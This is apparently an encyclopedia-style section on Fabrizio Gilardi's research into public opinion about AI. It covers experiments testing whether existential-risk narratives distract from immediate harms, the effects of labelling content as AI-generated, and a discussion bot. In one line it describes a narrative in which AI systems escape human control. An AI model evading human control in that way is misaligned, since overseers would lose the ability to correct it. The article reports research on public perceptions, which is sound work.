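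Törnberg (2024) reports contrary evidence in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, which asked models to identify a politician's party from a single tweet. Party membership is on record, so this test could show a model doing better than experts, which Gilardi's could not. Identifying a party is also a narrower task than identifying how someone defines a problem.

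GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The advice to check a model against careful human labels for each new task has lasted better. Gilardi later co-wrote a paper on hate speech detection that supports this advice. Its title includes the claim that fine-tuned language models require "high-quality data", and Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues cite the paper to support their own labelling procedure. In another study of hate speech, Gloria Gennaro, Gilardi and others found that a few users produce most of it, and that replies challenging them mostly fail to stop the worst offenders. Gilardi also has a Swiss grant, running from 2024 to 2028, for research on online discourse.

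PRODIGI also took up AI as a subject, not only as a tool. In October 2023 the University of Zurich (2023) hosted a workshop where Atoosa Kasirzadeh, then at the University of Edinburgh, gave a keynote on AI's existential risks. The project's report for the period to June 2025, published in CORDIS's *Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy*, gives AI, content moderation and encryption as examples of technologies whose dangers people define differently. Some warn that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while others say its real risks are more immediate and more limited.

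## Experiments on AI and public opinion

While Gilardi's team was testing ChatGPT as an annotator, AI was becoming a political issue. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics answered that the real problems were biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation. The dispute suited PRODIGI because people disagreed about what the problem was. Gilardi does not seem to have published a personal account of why he took up the subject, but the project's report on CORDIS describes generative AI as a good test case, both as a subject of debate and as a research tool.

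PRODIGI had planned survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different material and then ask everyone the same questions, so they can attribute differences between the groups' answers to the material. In the project's experiments on social media, flagging false information changed people's views on content moderation only moderately, while rewarding users with tokens encouraged them to share news, including misinformation.

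### Four narratives about generative AI

Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, set out what such experiments on AI might test. Their co-authors included Anita Gohdes, a co-founder of the Digital Democracy Lab. The short commentary sorted the public debate into four narratives:

- The existential-risk narrative warns that AI systems could escape human control, with catastrophic consequences that might include human extinction.
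- The "effective accelerationist" narrative calls for rapid development, because AI could help to solve global problems and its existential risks are close to zero.
- The immediate-risks narrative concentrates on harms such as deepfake pornography, unequal access to the technology and its environmental cost.
- The balanced-risks narrative takes both kinds of risk seriously and looks for policies that reduce them together.

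These are problem definitions like those Gilardi had studied in the debate on smoking bans. According to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), the commentary also reported that 46 percent of news articles on generative AI were negative and that positive coverage had declined. Gilardi and his co-authors warned that a dominant narrative could skew research priorities and policy, and might serve commercial or political interests. They had little evidence on whether it did, and the commentary was mainly a call to collect such evidence.

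Supporters of the immediate-risks narrative claim that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI causes today. This claim was easier to test than the narrative's other claims.

### The distraction hypothesis

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023 and added that talk of extinction suits technology companies. *Nature* published an editorial making a similar case that year. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat the distraction argument as one of three common objections to the existential-risk view and note that scholars had rarely examined such objections rigorously.

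The argument assumes that attention is limited, so that someone who starts worrying about extinction will worry less about biased hiring software. But a frightening story about AI could just as easily make the technology look more dangerous in general, and increase concern about hiring software too.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

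One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short lead text. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would react to the content rather than to differences in tone or political slant.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, recording them and the planned analyses before collecting the data. This stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. However, testing 69 hypotheses at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce three or four "significant" results on average even if no headline had any effect. They therefore also reported adjusted P values, which set a stricter standard when there are many tests.

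The main question in the first study was about AI's *capability*, or how likely it was to "cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this mixed up two judgements. A respondent might consider extinction very unlikely but disastrous, and job losses almost certain but manageable. In the second study they asked separately about *likelihood* over the next ten years and about *impact* if the outcome occurred. The third study included all three questions.

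Respondents thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were much more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, since existential harms include human extinction, and it raises some doubt about how respondents understood the impact question.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. The distraction hypothesis predicts negative numbers wherever people rated immediate risks.

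| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
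| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, but only the one from Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from zero after adjustment.

The exception is the −0.42 effect in Study 2. People who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The result was significant before adjustment but narrowly missed the threshold afterwards. The effect is not trivial. Relative to the length of the scale, it is about two-thirds the size of the effect on existential risks in Study 1.

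Study 3 is the main reason to be cautious about the drop in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi asked a larger sample about impact again, and had each person rate every statement instead of just one. The estimated effect was slightly positive. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one. Study 3 also had no British participants, so the earlier result could still have come from the British half of the sample. Hoes and Gilardi concluded, more cautiously than in their article's title, that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction.

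In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release on the study, Gilardi said that "the public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or'" and that people need to understand both present and possible future problems. This position is close to the balanced-risks narrative from the commentary. The experiments give it some support, since they suggest that warning people about one kind of risk doesn't make them dismiss the other, but they don't show how serious either risk is.

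### Responses and later evidence

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, accepted the finding and called it "rather definitive". When Hoes announced it on social media, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". Mowshowitz thought the phrase totally inappropriate, but reasoned that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result. He also pointed out that respondents had rated existential risks as less likely, which is not quite the same as being less concerned about them. That is a fair criticism of how Hoes and Gilardi summarised their results. But Mowshowitz overstated the evidence when he wrote that existential-risk headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms, because that effect weakened in Study 3.

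The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, said when the article was published that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from distraction among the groups that lobby governments. He didn't think the second kind had occurred either, and cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an early example of the two camps benefiting from each other's work. Mowshowitz thought campaigns about AI ethics had done some damage in the other direction, by making politicians hostile to the word "safety".

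Hoes and Gilardi showed people only five headlines and measured their opinions once, right afterwards, whereas people who follow the news may read about AI catastrophe for months. Two studies from 2026 used longer material. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards these readers were much gloomier about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding of no distraction only loosely, because the questions were about whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, not about how much that worried people, and the researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers.

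*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at an hour-long Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. People who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical, and the survey included no questions about AI's present harms, so it can't show whether greater exposure to the existential-risk narrative distracts people from those harms.

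The finding that immediate harms concern people more has better support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children worked best. The researchers want the public to demand stricter rules on AI, and some of them worry about extinction themselves, so they would presumably have preferred a different result.

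A harder problem for the study is that many people who make the distraction argument worry less about public opinion than about lawmakers, funders and journalists, who have limited budgets and time and may neglect present harms. A survey respondent can rate every risk highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends its session on runaway superintelligence has no time left for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to regulation and funding.

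Public concern doesn't translate directly into policy either. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between hypothetical ways of regulating AI. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Americans shared this preference, although their government's policy emphasised innovation. If governments can depart this far from what people want, stable public concern about immediate harms doesn't guarantee that those harms will get political attention.

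### What people do when they know it is AI

Gilardi's other AI experiments examine how people react when they learn that AI produced what they are reading. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) studied the labels that social media companies had begun to attach to such content. In their first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. Journalists or other people had written some versions, and ChatGPT the others. Altay and Gilardi put the AI label on some of the human-written headlines because platforms will inevitably make that mistake.

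Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people less inclined to believe or share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was small, at 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for labeling a headline as false. People didn't object to the writing itself. Without labels, they rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

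A second experiment helped explain the reaction. The label had no detectable effect on participants who read that "AI-generated" meant AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It lowered belief among those who read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and among those who got no explanation, who had apparently assumed the same. Altay and Gilardi advised platforms to explain what their labels mean and to mark false content as false, whether a person or AI produced it.

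In *Quality perceptions and intended engagement in response to AI-generated and AI-assisted news*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) told people about the use of AI only after they had judged the text. In May 2024, 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland each read two excerpts of up to 150 words on Swiss politics. One group read articles from the public broadcaster SRF, another read versions rewritten by ChatGPT, and a third read articles ChatGPT had written from only the original title and lead.

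The researchers had expected lower ratings for the AI texts, but all three groups gave similar scores for expertise, readability and credibility. Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore and not merely too small to detect, indicated that any differences were within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The ratings measured readers' perceptions of the articles, not their accuracy. Readers in the third group found the articles as credible as the journalists' work, even though ChatGPT had generated all the content beyond the title and lead.

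After learning about the AI, people in the two AI groups were more willing to read on than those who had read the journalists' work, by 0.57 and 0.70 points on a five-point scale. They were not detectably more willing to read AI-written news in future. Gilardi and his co-authors attribute the difference to curiosity, which seems right, since someone who has just learned that a machine wrote an article may well want to look at it again. Curiosity also explains why disclosure could make people less willing to read in the experiment on labels but more willing here.

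In a third setting, disclosure made little difference. *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments in which groups of four or five people discussed for ten minutes whether health care should use AI. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments that the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it posted an argument that nobody had mentioned, starting with "Have you considered". The bot appeared as an ordinary participant or as a moderator, and in the second experiment some groups also saw a label identifying it as an AI.

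The first experiment had 1,786 participants and the second had 2,611. Participants used more distinct arguments when the bot was present. In the second experiment, groups without it averaged 15.4 arguments. Groups with a bot moderator averaged 17.4, or 16.6 when it was labeled as an AI, but the difference between the two labels was not statistically significant. When the bot posed as a participant, it had a clear effect in the first experiment but none in the second.

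The bot contributes three arguments of its own, and the count includes arguments that people took up in reply to it, so a gain of one or two per group is modest. Participation did not become more balanced. Vuk and her co-authors had also expected people to find the discussion more representative of different views, but in the second experiment most of the groups with a bot found it less representative and felt they had less opportunity to contribute.

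### From the public to researchers

The 2024 commentary had warned that narratives could influence what researchers study, which surveys of the public cannot test. For *Societal AI research has become less interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) collected 101,919 technical AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and trained a program to recognise sentences about ethical values or social problems, such as fairness, safety, health care and misinformation. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications.

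Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, devoted 20.9 percent of the sentences in their abstracts, introductions and conclusions to such matters, compared with 7.8 percent for teams made up only of computer scientists. But the computer science teams' share of all such sentences rose from 49 percent in 2014 to 71.2 percent in 2024, while the share from the teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7 to 3.8 percent. Markus and his co-authors suggested that norms in computer science had changed, that the field had moved towards applied work, and that computational social science had blurred the boundary between disciplines. However, a sentence about fairness in an introduction takes little effort to write, and the count doesn't measure how well a paper deals with the problem.

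The overall level of social concern in the papers showed no clear trend over the decade. If the extinction debate of 2023 had driven social questions out of AI research altogether, the level should have fallen. But the program counted safety, fairness and misinformation all as social concerns, so the overall level would not show a shift from one to another. The three researchers presented related work at a Zurich workshop in September 2025, and the University of Zurich's *Digital Democracy Workshop Program 2025* (2025) lists it under a title that adds the role of "media narratives".

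In 2026 Gilardi and Hoes became Zurich's leads in a network of 26 researchers from six European universities. *Democracy and AI*, from the university alliance Una Europa, describes the network's aim as developing a framework for assessing AI's potential benefits to democracy and its potential harms, including disinformation and election manipulation. Tom Louwerse of Leiden and Stefan Müller of University College Dublin coordinate the network, and its programme included a workshop in Dublin in June. Una Europa gave the network €39,943 for the year for meetings, training and preparing larger grant applications.
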